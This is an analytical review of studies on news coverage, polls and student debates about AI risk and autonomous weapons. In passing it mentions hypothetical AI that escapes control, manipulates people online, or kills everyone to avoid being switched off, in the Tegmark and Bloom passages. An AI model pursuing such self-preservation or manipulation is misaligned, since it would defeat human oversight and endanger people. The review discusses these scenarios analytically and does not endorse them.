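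Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control of AI, such as Skynet in the Terminator films, rose to more than three times its 1980s level. But the workers found only 231 mentions of this fear in thirty years, so the yearly percentages are based on few examples. A paragraph also counted if only one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, but they used a program trained on the newspaper's paragraphs.

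Chuan and colleagues studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post from January 2009 to September 2018. Three graduate students coded 399 articles by hand. Of these, 53% mentioned a benefit and 48% mentioned a risk, and business was the main topic of more than a third. The risks mentioned most often were AI's shortcomings, lost jobs and loss of privacy. The share of articles that discussed ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018.

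Journalists wrote quite specifically about misuse and jobs, but much more vaguely about runaway machines and threats to human existence, and they seldom explained how a machine might escape control. Chuan and colleagues drew their sample from five newspapers, but the New York Times supplied well over half of the articles in that pool. Fast and Horvitz also studied the Times, so the two sets of results are less independent than they appear.

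Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used a computer program to look for frames in 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian and the technology sites Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. The program sorted the articles into 14 groups that shared distinctive words, and the researchers named each group after its top words. These groups, such as "A.I. & Healthcare" and "A.I. Weapons", are closer to what Chuan and colleagues call topics than to frames. The group on governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. A separate measure of emotional language suggested that coverage became more critical over time, and that the two newspapers were slightly more negative than the two technology sites.

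Nguyen and Hekman also searched for words that signal four "data risks": biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and misinformation. More than half of the articles contained at least one. The list did not include extinction or loss of control, so an article that discussed only those could be counted as free of risk. A word such as "privacy" would also count whether the journalist was accusing a company of invading it or praising one for protecting it. The rise in criticism is believable, since Chuan and colleagues' human coders saw something similar in 2018, but most of the criticism was about how companies and governments were already using AI.

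By mid-2021, interest had cooled. For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen had three graduate students code 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks 37%. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses. Few journalists repeated grand promises about AI, and more pointed out that it had fallen short of earlier ones, as IBM's Watson had. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic.

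Vicsek and colleagues concluded that these newspapers were more cautious than their reputation for hype suggests. They seem right about that year, but their sample ended five months before ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how the same newspapers covered AI during the boom. It does show that a well-informed American reader in early 2022 had seen plenty of support for the not-yet argument in the news pages.

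### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The study used 18 heavily visited free sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India, rather than elite newspapers. The 5,846 articles collected averaged 132 a month before the release and 842 a month after it. Software labelled every sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

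The software can label a sentence as being about danger when AI isn't the danger, as with the invented headline, so two people read 400 of the labelled sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. This is better evidence of growing alarm than the software's figures, because the readers could distinguish stories about dangerous AI from stories about AI that detects danger.

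Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the change to particular abuses, such as more convincing fraud. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 30.5% of the later sample. Some of these may have been about extinction, but a sentence that mentions only "the dangers of AI" doesn't show which dangers the writer meant.

Swedish coverage changed in a similar way. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) separated articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, from articles about long-term risks. After ChatGPT's release, coverage of short-term risks grew most, while coverage of long-term risks grew more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

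João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers treated the arrival of AI as unavoidable and its outcome as uncertain, and all three often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães objected that this sense of inevitability serves big technology companies and leaves too little space for people who want to resist them. His objection applies to frightened coverage as much as to excited coverage, since articles about AI killing everyone and articles about AI curing cancer can both assume that somebody will build it.

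### Differences between countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared news coverage of AI risk in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the harms reported in 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and sort them into seven categories. On a sample of 300 harms, the model's sorting agreed well with their own.

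South African outlets covered economic, social and environmental harm the most, in 45% of their articles, compared with 37% in the United States and 25% in Israel. American outlets wrote least about malicious use (31%) and Australian outlets most (39%). Discrimination and toxic content appeared most in Israel and South Africa and least in India. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain the higher coverage in South Africa and Israel, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also used only free English-language articles, which leaves out the Hebrew and Hindi press.

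Studies comparing languages and regions also find differences in coverage, though not always over extinction. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) combined automated topic-finding with close reading of 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Journalists wrote more about business and surveillance in English, and more about education and work in Spanish. A narrative of AI against humanity, which included warnings of extinction, was about equally prominent in both languages. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2026), Bárbara Mota analysed 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in six newspapers from the global North and six from the global South, and found that coverage differed between the two regions.

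### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

Allaham and colleagues also grouped US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from a media-monitoring website. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 37% of articles from left-leaning outlets and 26% of those from right-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets wrote more often about malicious use (43% against 36%) and about discrimination and toxic content (36% against 25%).

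Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets both worried about biased AI, but they reported on different kinds of bias. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a false face match. A law that satisfied one group might not address the other's concerns. In the system failures category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails. Right-leaning outlets supplied under 6% of the American articles, or roughly 460, so a few websites that published often could have shaped these results.

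British evidence is mixed on whether news outlets cover AI differently depending on their political leaning. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics, and a later study of headlines that found no strong divide.

### Who gets quoted

News articles about AI usually cite company employees or executives. Chuan and colleagues found people from business in 65% of the articles they studied and scientists in 29%. Of the 208 articles Vicsek and colleagues coded, 155 cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist.

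The tone of articles varied greatly with the sources they cited. Benefits dominated 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of those that cited only outsiders or nobody. The quotations may not have caused this difference, since reporters will naturally call the manufacturer about a product launch and a lawyer about a wrongful arrest. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, drawbacks still dominated 38% in the New York Times, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

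Politicians were critical voices in that sample too, since 63% of the articles that cited them focused mainly on AI's drawbacks. Ryazanov and colleagues found more quotations and mentions of leaders, including executives and lawmakers, in coverage after ChatGPT's release. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators on AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

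Executives are prominent in the frightening stories too. Paganoni and Becerra observe that major technology leaders often shape the narrative of extinction. This helps explain the appeal of the hype argument, because regular newspaper readers will have seen the same few companies make both the promises and the warnings. The group of reporters is also small. Nguyen and Hekman found that one journalist, Cade Metz, had written close to 200 of the 3,098 articles they studied, first for Wired and later for the New York Times.

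### Hype or alarm?

Much of the disagreement comes from which outlets researchers sample. Vicsek and colleagues found, in the same year and with the same coders, that benefits dominated 58% of articles in the Wall Street Journal and 29% in the Washington Post. Researchers who sample business or technology titles therefore tend to find enthusiasm. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) reports generally positive coverage in 22,230 articles from ten technology sites between 2006 and July 2024, though both positive and negative language have increased since 2022.

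The period each study covers also matters. Vicsek and colleagues describe caution during a lull, while Ryazanov and colleagues describe alarm during the six months when ChatGPT became famous and the pause letter appeared.

Most of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from their definitions. Vicsek and colleagues define hype as requiring both grandiose promises and a rise in coverage, so a mildly favourable article about a useful product doesn't qualify. Carma, which rated 57% of its 2025 articles as positive, would presumably count that article as positive. Its 57% is also compatible with the 44.8% of articles in which Ryazanov and colleagues found danger, because a favourable article can mention a risk. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) measured emotional tone and language about the future separately in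 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. Over the seven years, the tone became slightly more negative while language about the future became more positive, so two researchers who each used only one of these measures would have reported opposite trends.

Popular news sites became more alarmed about AI after ChatGPT's release, but coverage in general seems to have stayed more favourable than hostile. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that the press as a whole promoted AI to the public or frightened people about it.

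### How much coverage was about extinction?

The best count comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider survey covering 27 countries. It collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, and GPT-4o identified a negative effect of AI in 16,312 of them. Existential risk, which included loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312, compared with about 25% for economic risks, 14% for privacy and 2% for environmental damage. About 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all those collected, mentioned existential risk.

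Earlier researchers counted different things, so their figures can't form a trend line.

| Period | Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2016 | Fast and Horvitz | Mentions of losing control of AI | 231, in more than 8,000 paragraphs |
| 2009–2018 | Chuan and colleagues | Articles mainly about threats from AI | 34 of 399 |
| 2021–2022 | Vicsek and colleagues | Articles that mentioned a threat to humanity's existence | "a few" of 208 |
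| 2022–2024 | Allaham and colleagues | Articles that reported an existential risk | 7.24% of 16,312 articles reporting harm |

The 7.24% figure is approximate because GPT-4o sorted some harms incorrectly. When Allaham and colleagues checked its sorting against 1,060 harms they had coded themselves, it had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. Existential risk's share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. Across the countries, right-leaning outlets reported existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), which fits the pattern in the American articles.

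None of these researchers compared coverage of existential risk before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends on the last day of that month. The 7.24% figure combines the 17 months up to the end of May 2023 with the 17 months that followed, so it would not show a surge that summer. Even if the share stayed the same, readers would have seen the subject more often because there was so much more news about AI. If a constant 3% of articles dealt with extinction, the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed would have gone from publishing about 4 such articles a month to about 25.

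Carma's figures, the most recent of these, end in December 2025 and measure tone, so they can't show whether journalists were writing more about extinction by autumn 2026.

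## Why did killer robots come to stand for AI danger?

"Killer robots" can mean autonomous weapons or the robots in films that rebel against their makers. An autonomous weapon, which might be a drone, a missile or a gun turret, can do exactly what its owners intended. The two call for different remedies, because a treaty could forbid armies to use autonomous weapons but would do little to restrain a superintelligence that had escaped control.

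*The Terminator* (1984) has both computer-controlled weapons and a computer that tries to wipe out humanity. In its backstory, the American military puts a computer called Skynet in charge of its weapons. Skynet decides that people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and builds machines to hunt the survivors. Someone who knows the story can easily go from "armies shouldn't let computers decide whom to kill" to "computers will decide to kill us all" without noticing that the subject has changed.

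Headline writers mixed them up too. A 2015 interview in which Andrew Ng compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars appeared as "The case against killer robots". By then, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had spent nearly two years lobbying against autonomous weapons. Pictures added to the confusion, and journalists weren't solely to blame. The Journal, an Irish news site, illustrated a poll about autonomous weapons with a robot at one of the campaign's own photocalls. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) showed a real weapon, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, but nothing in the article indicates that it chooses its own targets.

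### From a campaign to a deadlock

In the 2007 paper "Killer robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmer could not have foreseen the crime, the operator did not control the weapon, and the commander could point to the machine's complexity. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty banning the weapons before armies came to depend on them.

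In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter from AI researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would be cheap and need no rare materials. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) noted that the signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Both men had recently warned the public about machines that nobody could control, so newspaper readers could understandably have taken the letter for the same warning.

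The institute and Stuart Russell then made a short film, *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find politicians and students and kill them with small explosive charges. The drones obey whoever launched them rather than rebelling out of malice, and the survivors can't tell who launched them. The film therefore presented the danger as misuse, and its killer robots looked like toys instead of metal skeletons.

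Opponents of a ban also have serious arguments, and *Students Debate Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Other AI Issues*, Bauschard's 2026 guide for school debaters, presents several. Warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and in its automatic mode it shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. A ban on every weapon that fires without human approval would include it. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots, which gives both armies a reason to let drones finish attacks on their own. A ban is also hard to verify because the difference between a legal and an illegal weapon may be a software setting.

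The first argument applies more to a badly drafted ban than to bans in general, since a treaty could exempt missile defences. Verification is the harder problem, because a country that keeps the treaty can't easily check whether its rivals do.

Diplomats have made slow progress, and the three UN resolutions they have backed since 2023 don't oblige anyone to give up a weapon. The General Assembly's first came in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots, the name the campaign now uses. *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reports that 166 countries voted for a second in December 2024, with 3 against and 15 abstaining. The Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

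Countries discussed binding rules in separate talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and any single country can block them. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban next (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)). On 21 November they got an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Activists told Associated Press that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language. They also said that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

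### The disputes of 2026

Two of the biggest arguments about military AI in 2026 involved software rather than robots. In the first, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The military had already built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which analyses possible targets. According to Bauschard, the Pentagon refused, and by early March it had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, a designation the company challenged in court. The second argument was about American air strikes on Iran that year, which reportedly relied on AI to select targets and were followed by reports of civilian deaths.

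In cases like these a person may still approve each strike, so campaigners can't just call the system a killer robot. But that approval can involve little scrutiny. Bauschard cites reporting that a Ukrainian platform called Avengers finds up to 12,000 targets a week, which is more than one a minute, day and night. Exhausted analysts approve recommendations they have no time to check. If that is typical, requiring a human to make the final decision would leave much of the danger in place.

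Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the same rule in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), which could be a promise about weapons, runaway machines, or both.

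### What the public thinks of the weapons

The campaign argued from the start that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, which is partly a legal claim. Under the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty applies. Lawyers can therefore argue that a weapon is already illegal if most people find it abhorrent.

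The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim with a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in May 2013. In the poll, 55% opposed fully autonomous weapons and 53% supported the campaign for a ban (Carpenter 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*). Opposition was strongest among active-duty troops. Because critics had called the name "killer robots" a scare tactic, Carpenter showed some respondents that term and others "fully autonomous weapons" (Carpenter 2013, *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*). The 55% figure averages the results for both wordings.

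Later polls avoided the loaded name "killer robots". The campaign commissioned a survey in late 2018 in which Ipsos described systems able to select and attack targets without human intervention, explained how they differ from existing drones, and asked how people felt about their use in war. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that, among 18,795 adults, 61% were opposed, up from 56% in 2017, and 22% were in favour. In the United States 52% were opposed, close to Carpenter's figure. India was the clearest exception, with 50% in favour and 37% opposed. Among opponents, 66% worried that the weapons would cross a moral line and 54% that they would be unaccountable.

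Two years later the figures had barely changed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposed and 21% in favour across 28 countries. The samples represented the general population in only 18 of those countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

Support for a ban was higher still. *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned* (Corpuz-Bosshart, 2015) reports that 67% of respondents to a University of British Columbia survey wanted a worldwide ban. But the survey is weak evidence about any one country's public, because only a little over a thousand people from 54 countries took part, or about 20 per country. YouGov did better in October 2019, when it asked people in ten European countries whether their own country should work towards an international ban (Human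 Rights Watch, *Europe poll supports killer robots ban*, 2019). Support was 72% in Switzerland and 81% in Ireland, and only 13% of respondents across the ten countries were opposed (Swissinfo, *Poll*). The campaign also paid for this survey, and the question left out the possible drawbacks of a ban and whether Russia would obey it.

### Would people change their minds?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped rewrite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, suspected that people would oppose such weapons less once they heard a reason to want them. In an experiment published in 2016, he gave groups of Americans different background information and compared their answers with those of a group that got none. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not.

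The group with no extra information mostly opposed the weapons, as Carpenter's respondents had. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, for instance to protect American forces. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

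Carpenter objected, in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that the background information all came from the case for the weapons. Horowitz replied that this was deliberate, because the 2013 poll had already shown that people started out opposed and the question was how firmly. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it limits what the results can show, because in a real public debate people would hear about massacres and malfunctions as well as soldiers' lives. Horowitz expected such information to increase opposition, but had not tested this. The experiment also used a convenience sample, which was not representative. Although saving American lives was the main reason supporters gave in the 2013 poll, Carpenter noted that active-duty personnel did not share this reasoning.

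Newer experiments support and refine Horowitz's main finding. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target changed support in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed* that how stable someone's view is depends on moral conviction, and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its likely results. A more accurate weapon might win over someone who fears mistakes, but not someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

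The largest recent survey found more acceptance than the campaign's polls. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from reading satellite images to a system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". This last use scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). The wording probably explains part of the gap with Ipsos, because the question described a defence system and enemy units and did not mention "lethal" weapons choosing targets.

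Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral objections to machines that kill. People with strong objections gave lower scores to the fully autonomous system, but hardly differed from others on the six uses taken together. General optimism about AI mattered far more. People who saw more risk in AI, including loss of control and threats to humanity, were slightly more accepting of its military use. One would expect the opposite if people feared the weapon and the film monster as one thing. Perhaps some respondents think that if a technology is dangerous, their own army can't do without it. The survey can't show whether this is true, and its risk questions also covered jobs and elections.

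Americans seem to want something between banning AI weapons and deploying them. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 adults taken during the Anthropic dispute, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before lethal force is used. While 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, 49% preferred to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. By 53% to 29%, respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as autonomous weapons rather than be required to give the military full access.

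### Does the robot mislead?

Many people who worry about superintelligence dislike the image of the killer robot. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained about articles illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He argued that such pictures wrongly suggest that AI needs a body, consciousness and malice to be dangerous. In his view, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would need only an internet connection, through which it could make money, hire people and manipulate them. It could also pursue that goal without feelings, as a heat-seeking missile pursues its target.

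The complaint is correct about the technology, and the mistaken picture has practical effects. Someone who pictures a metal soldier can see none around and conclude that the danger is far off. Some survey respondents give AI's lack of a body as a reason not to fear it. The picture also makes it easier to dismiss the risk as science fiction. LeCun and Zador called their reassuring article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, though Russell's reply to them was about a robot whose only goal was to fetch coffee.

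The killer robot was a useful symbol because people remember it and it came with a specific demand. "Don't let machines decide whom to kill" fits on a placard, and diplomats can negotiate over it. In 2015 nobody could have drafted a treaty on superintelligence that a foreign ministry would have taken seriously. The Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots* in the same year that its co-founder criticised pictures of killer robots, but the two are compatible because the film is about real weapons.

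It is less clear how much the image achieved, and there is still no treaty thirteen years after the campaign began. Opposition in the Ipsos polls was high without the name, so people did not need the word "robot" to dislike the weapons. The name may still have helped by getting the issue into newspapers at all. According to *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), researchers had seldom used observational data to test such effects of popular culture on policy.

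### Has software replaced the robot?

Specialists now talk more about hacking, engineered diseases and software agents that ignore instructions than about robot soldiers. It is hard to tell whether the public has made the same change. In the Morning Consult poll, 54% of Americans were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves. Similar shares were very concerned about misinformation (56%), secret tracking of what people do online (54%) and mass surveillance by the government (53%). Killer robots therefore remain a common worry about AI among Americans, but not the dominant one. The pollsters did not ask about engineered diseases or rogue software, so the poll can't show whether those worry people more.

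News coverage doesn't settle the matter either, because Allaham and colleagues counted articles about malicious use and existential risk but not articles about robots. A better test would be to ask the British again how they would describe AI to a friend. Robots came up often when Cave and colleagues asked this before ChatGPT, so a large fall would be good evidence that chatbots had changed how people picture AI.

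## What do school essays and debating contests show?

In 2016 ACT, the organisation behind an American college admissions test, published six sample essays on "intelligent machines". The students wrote about car factories, supermarket checkouts and people losing their jobs, and none described a robot attacking anybody. Two years later British teenagers were debating whether humanity should fear AI, and in 2025 American teenagers debated whether developing AGI was immoral. This change doesn't show that young people were becoming more alarmed, because adults wrote all three questions and a student in the debates might have to argue either side.

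### Six essays on intelligent machines

ACT's *Sample Prompt* opens with a paragraph about assembly-line robots, automated phone calls and shops without cashiers, followed by three perspectives. The first is that people lose part of their humanity when machines replace them, because everyday encounters no longer require courtesy. The second is that machines do repetitive and precise work better than humans and so make everyone more prosperous. The third is that we should welcome intelligent machines because they challenge our ideas of what humans can be. Students had to give their own view and relate it to at least one of these. Examiners marked essays on their ideas, support, organisation and language, and gave no credit for taking a particular view.

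ACT published one essay for each score.

| Score | Overall view | Main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclear | Machines take jobs, break easily and cost a lot, though they also help |
| 2 | Machines should not replace people | They are clever only when a human controls them, they break down, they take jobs, and they can't tell right from wrong |
| 3 | Machines have ups and downs | Relying on gadgets erodes courtesy, and precise machines take jobs, but competing with them makes people work harder |
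| 4 | Machines should have a limited role | Phones and self-checkouts reduce real contact, and a handful of people profit while others lose their jobs |
| 5 | The benefits outweigh the drawbacks | Machines lower prices, save shoppers time and open up new possibilities, as the aeroplane did |
| 6 | Society should slow down | Unemployed people can't buy what robots make, rudeness to machines spreads to people, and computers may soon match human intelligence |

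Five of the six students counted lost jobs as a harm. The exception, who scored 5, saw them as a saving, because a company that pays someone $50,000 a year for a simple task could buy a machine for $30,000 and charge its customers less. But the student who scored 6 argued that once enough people are out of work, too few can afford the goods. That assumes the replaced workers don't find other jobs, which neither student discussed.

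Four students wrote about courtesy, but ACT had largely suggested the idea to them. One repeated the prompt's list of "courtesy, respect, and tolerance". The worry about jobs is more likely to have been the students' own. None of the prompt's three perspectives presents unemployment as a problem, although the introduction mentions that robots now build cars where human workers once did.

The student who scored 2 wrote, "Machines can not be smart unless a human is controling it." This is the premise of the control argument, but the student concluded from it that machines which can't think shouldn't do jobs that require judgement. A researcher who coded the quoted sentence on its own would probably record it as a reassurance, though the student didn't offer one.

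Only the top-scoring essay comes close to discussing existential risk. The student wrote that computers might reach human intelligence as soon as 2025, and that society was moving "too fast to anticipate and prevent damage to the human species". The student wanted humanity to slow down, seven years before the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The forecast was too early, but it was closer than Andrew Ng's suggestion the year before that it might take centuries. ACT's examiners called the passage about these dangers "skillful reasoning", although the student gave no grounds for the date and didn't explain what the damage would be.

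Six essays can't show how common any of these arguments was. ACT chose them to illustrate its marking scale, and a student in an exam has good reason to take whichever side is easiest to support with examples. The prompt also steered students away from some subjects. It didn't ask about weapons, criminals or government rules, and none of the students mentioned them. To measure a change in students' arguments, a researcher would need hundreds of essays from an exam board that had used the same prompt twice, several years apart.

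### One motion, two guides

Debating Matters, a British competition for schools, comes closer to asking the same question twice. It has kept the motion "Humanity should fear advances in artificial intelligence" and updated the guide that debaters use to prepare. The introduction to Battle of Ideas' *Debating Matters 2018* (2018), the programme page for a championship debate between two schools, shares whole sentences with the introduction to Debating Matters' *Humanity should fear advances in artificial intelligence* (2024).

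Both introductions begin with machines beating people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Both also warn that facial recognition combined with security cameras threatens privacy, and quote Stephen Hawking's claim that AI "may replace humans altogether". In 2018 the other examples were driverless cars, X-ray diagnosis and an estimate by the Bank of England's chief economist that automation could take 15 million British jobs. By 2024 Debating Matters had replaced that estimate with a warning from the head of the International Monetary Fund that AI would affect 40% of jobs worldwide. The threatened workers now included lawyers and financiers as well as call-centre staff.

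The 2024 introduction also added material on ChatGPT, autonomous weapons and biological weapons developed with AI. Further down, the guide covered the extinction statement of May 2023. Perhaps the most telling change was a small one to the question that ended the introduction. In 2018 it asked whether "the perceived threats" were too great, which hinted that the threats might be imaginary. The 2024 version dropped that hint and asked whether "the risks" were too great.

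Other fears remained alongside existential risk, though. Debating Matters recommended six main articles to pupils speaking for the motion, on subjects that included inequality, conscious machines and AI driving people insane. One was Hanna and Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm*, which attacks the fear of extinction. It still supports the motion, which is only that humanity should "fear" AI. A speaker could win by arguing about wrongful arrests and lost jobs while dismissing superintelligence as a fantasy.

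Pupils opposing the motion got six articles about what AI can do for people, such as clearing landmines in Ukraine and detecting a cause of childhood blindness. The guide also mentioned past panics over weaving machines and bicycles, and Yann LeCun's worry that warnings would scare people away from a useful technology. But it gave pupils little help in explaining why a machine cleverer than people would stay under control. Pointing to AI's benefits is a fair reply to someone worried about privacy or jobs, who may decide they outweigh the harm, but a poor reply to someone worried about extinction, since nobody would be alive to enjoy them.

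Later that year Debating Matters produced a version of the guide, *DM Transatlantic* (2024), for a contest between British and American schools. The first article it recommended in support of the motion was a CNN story about an "extinction-level" threat, based on a report commissioned by the US State Department. But it still listed news stories from early 2018 and an older article headlined "Forget killer robots—bias is the real AI danger". Editors usually update a guide by adding to it, so guides are better evidence of when an argument arrived than of when people stopped using it.

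### American schools debate AGI

In early 2021 the National Speech & Debate Association, which sets topics for American schools, had students debate whether states should ban lethal autonomous weapons, as campaigners had demanded since 2013. Its resolution for March and April 2025 was "The development of Artificial General Intelligence is immoral". Among those who voted on the topic, 34% of coaches and 35% of students chose it.

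The new topic changed what speakers had to prove. Someone can support banning a weapon without accusing its designers of wrongdoing, for instance because every country would be safer if none had it, but anyone who calls the development of AGI immoral is accusing the people developing it.

The University of Utah's *Resolved*, a brief for student debaters, supplies arguments and quotations for both sides of a debate over whether AGI is immoral. In this debate format, each side proposes a value by which the judge should decide. The brief assigns the value of fairness to the side calling AGI immoral and progress to the side defending it.

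The case against AGI begins with bias. Researchers found that language models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English, and were more likely to sentence them to death for murder in hypothetical trials. An MIT experiment found that biased advice from AI misled clinicians as much as it misled people without medical training. The next argument is about jobs. After ChatGPT's release, weekly job advertisements on a large freelancing website fell by 21% for work that AI could easily automate, compared with more manual work, and advertisements for writing fell by 30%. The case ends with the arguments that cheap machine-made content could drive artists out of the market, and that people may feel better about wrongdoing when they leave it to an AI.

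On the other side, the brief argues that AI has no malevolent motives, that it depends on the morals of its users, and that it saves labour. In one review of medical imaging, clinicians had 62% fewer images to read when AI first removed the ones that did not need a human. The brief also argues that researchers must study AI before governments can regulate it.

The brief's case against AGI never mentions extinction, but its case for AGI does, apparently by accident. It quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom in the New Yorker to support the claim that AI lacks malevolent motives. Bloom agrees that chatbots have no malice, but says the real worry is unintended consequences. For example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might kill everyone so that nobody could switch it off. This is the same reasoning as in Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, and a debater who read out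 the whole quotation would give the other side one of its best arguments.

One cause of the confusion is the brief's definition of AGI, which says AGI is "also called AI", so debaters could use evidence about any AI product against AGI. But an image generator that draws only women when asked for people cleaning shows that a company released a flawed product. Showing that building AGI is wrong takes a further argument, and an opponent could ask whether a fair AGI would be acceptable. Someone who feared loss of control would answer no, because a system that treated everyone equally could still escape control.

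The argument that regulation requires research also has a gap. Officials can't write a good safety test for a system nobody understands, but the quotations in the brief support regulating AI and testing it under supervision, which governments can do without anyone developing AGI. Many countries, for example, banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a human.

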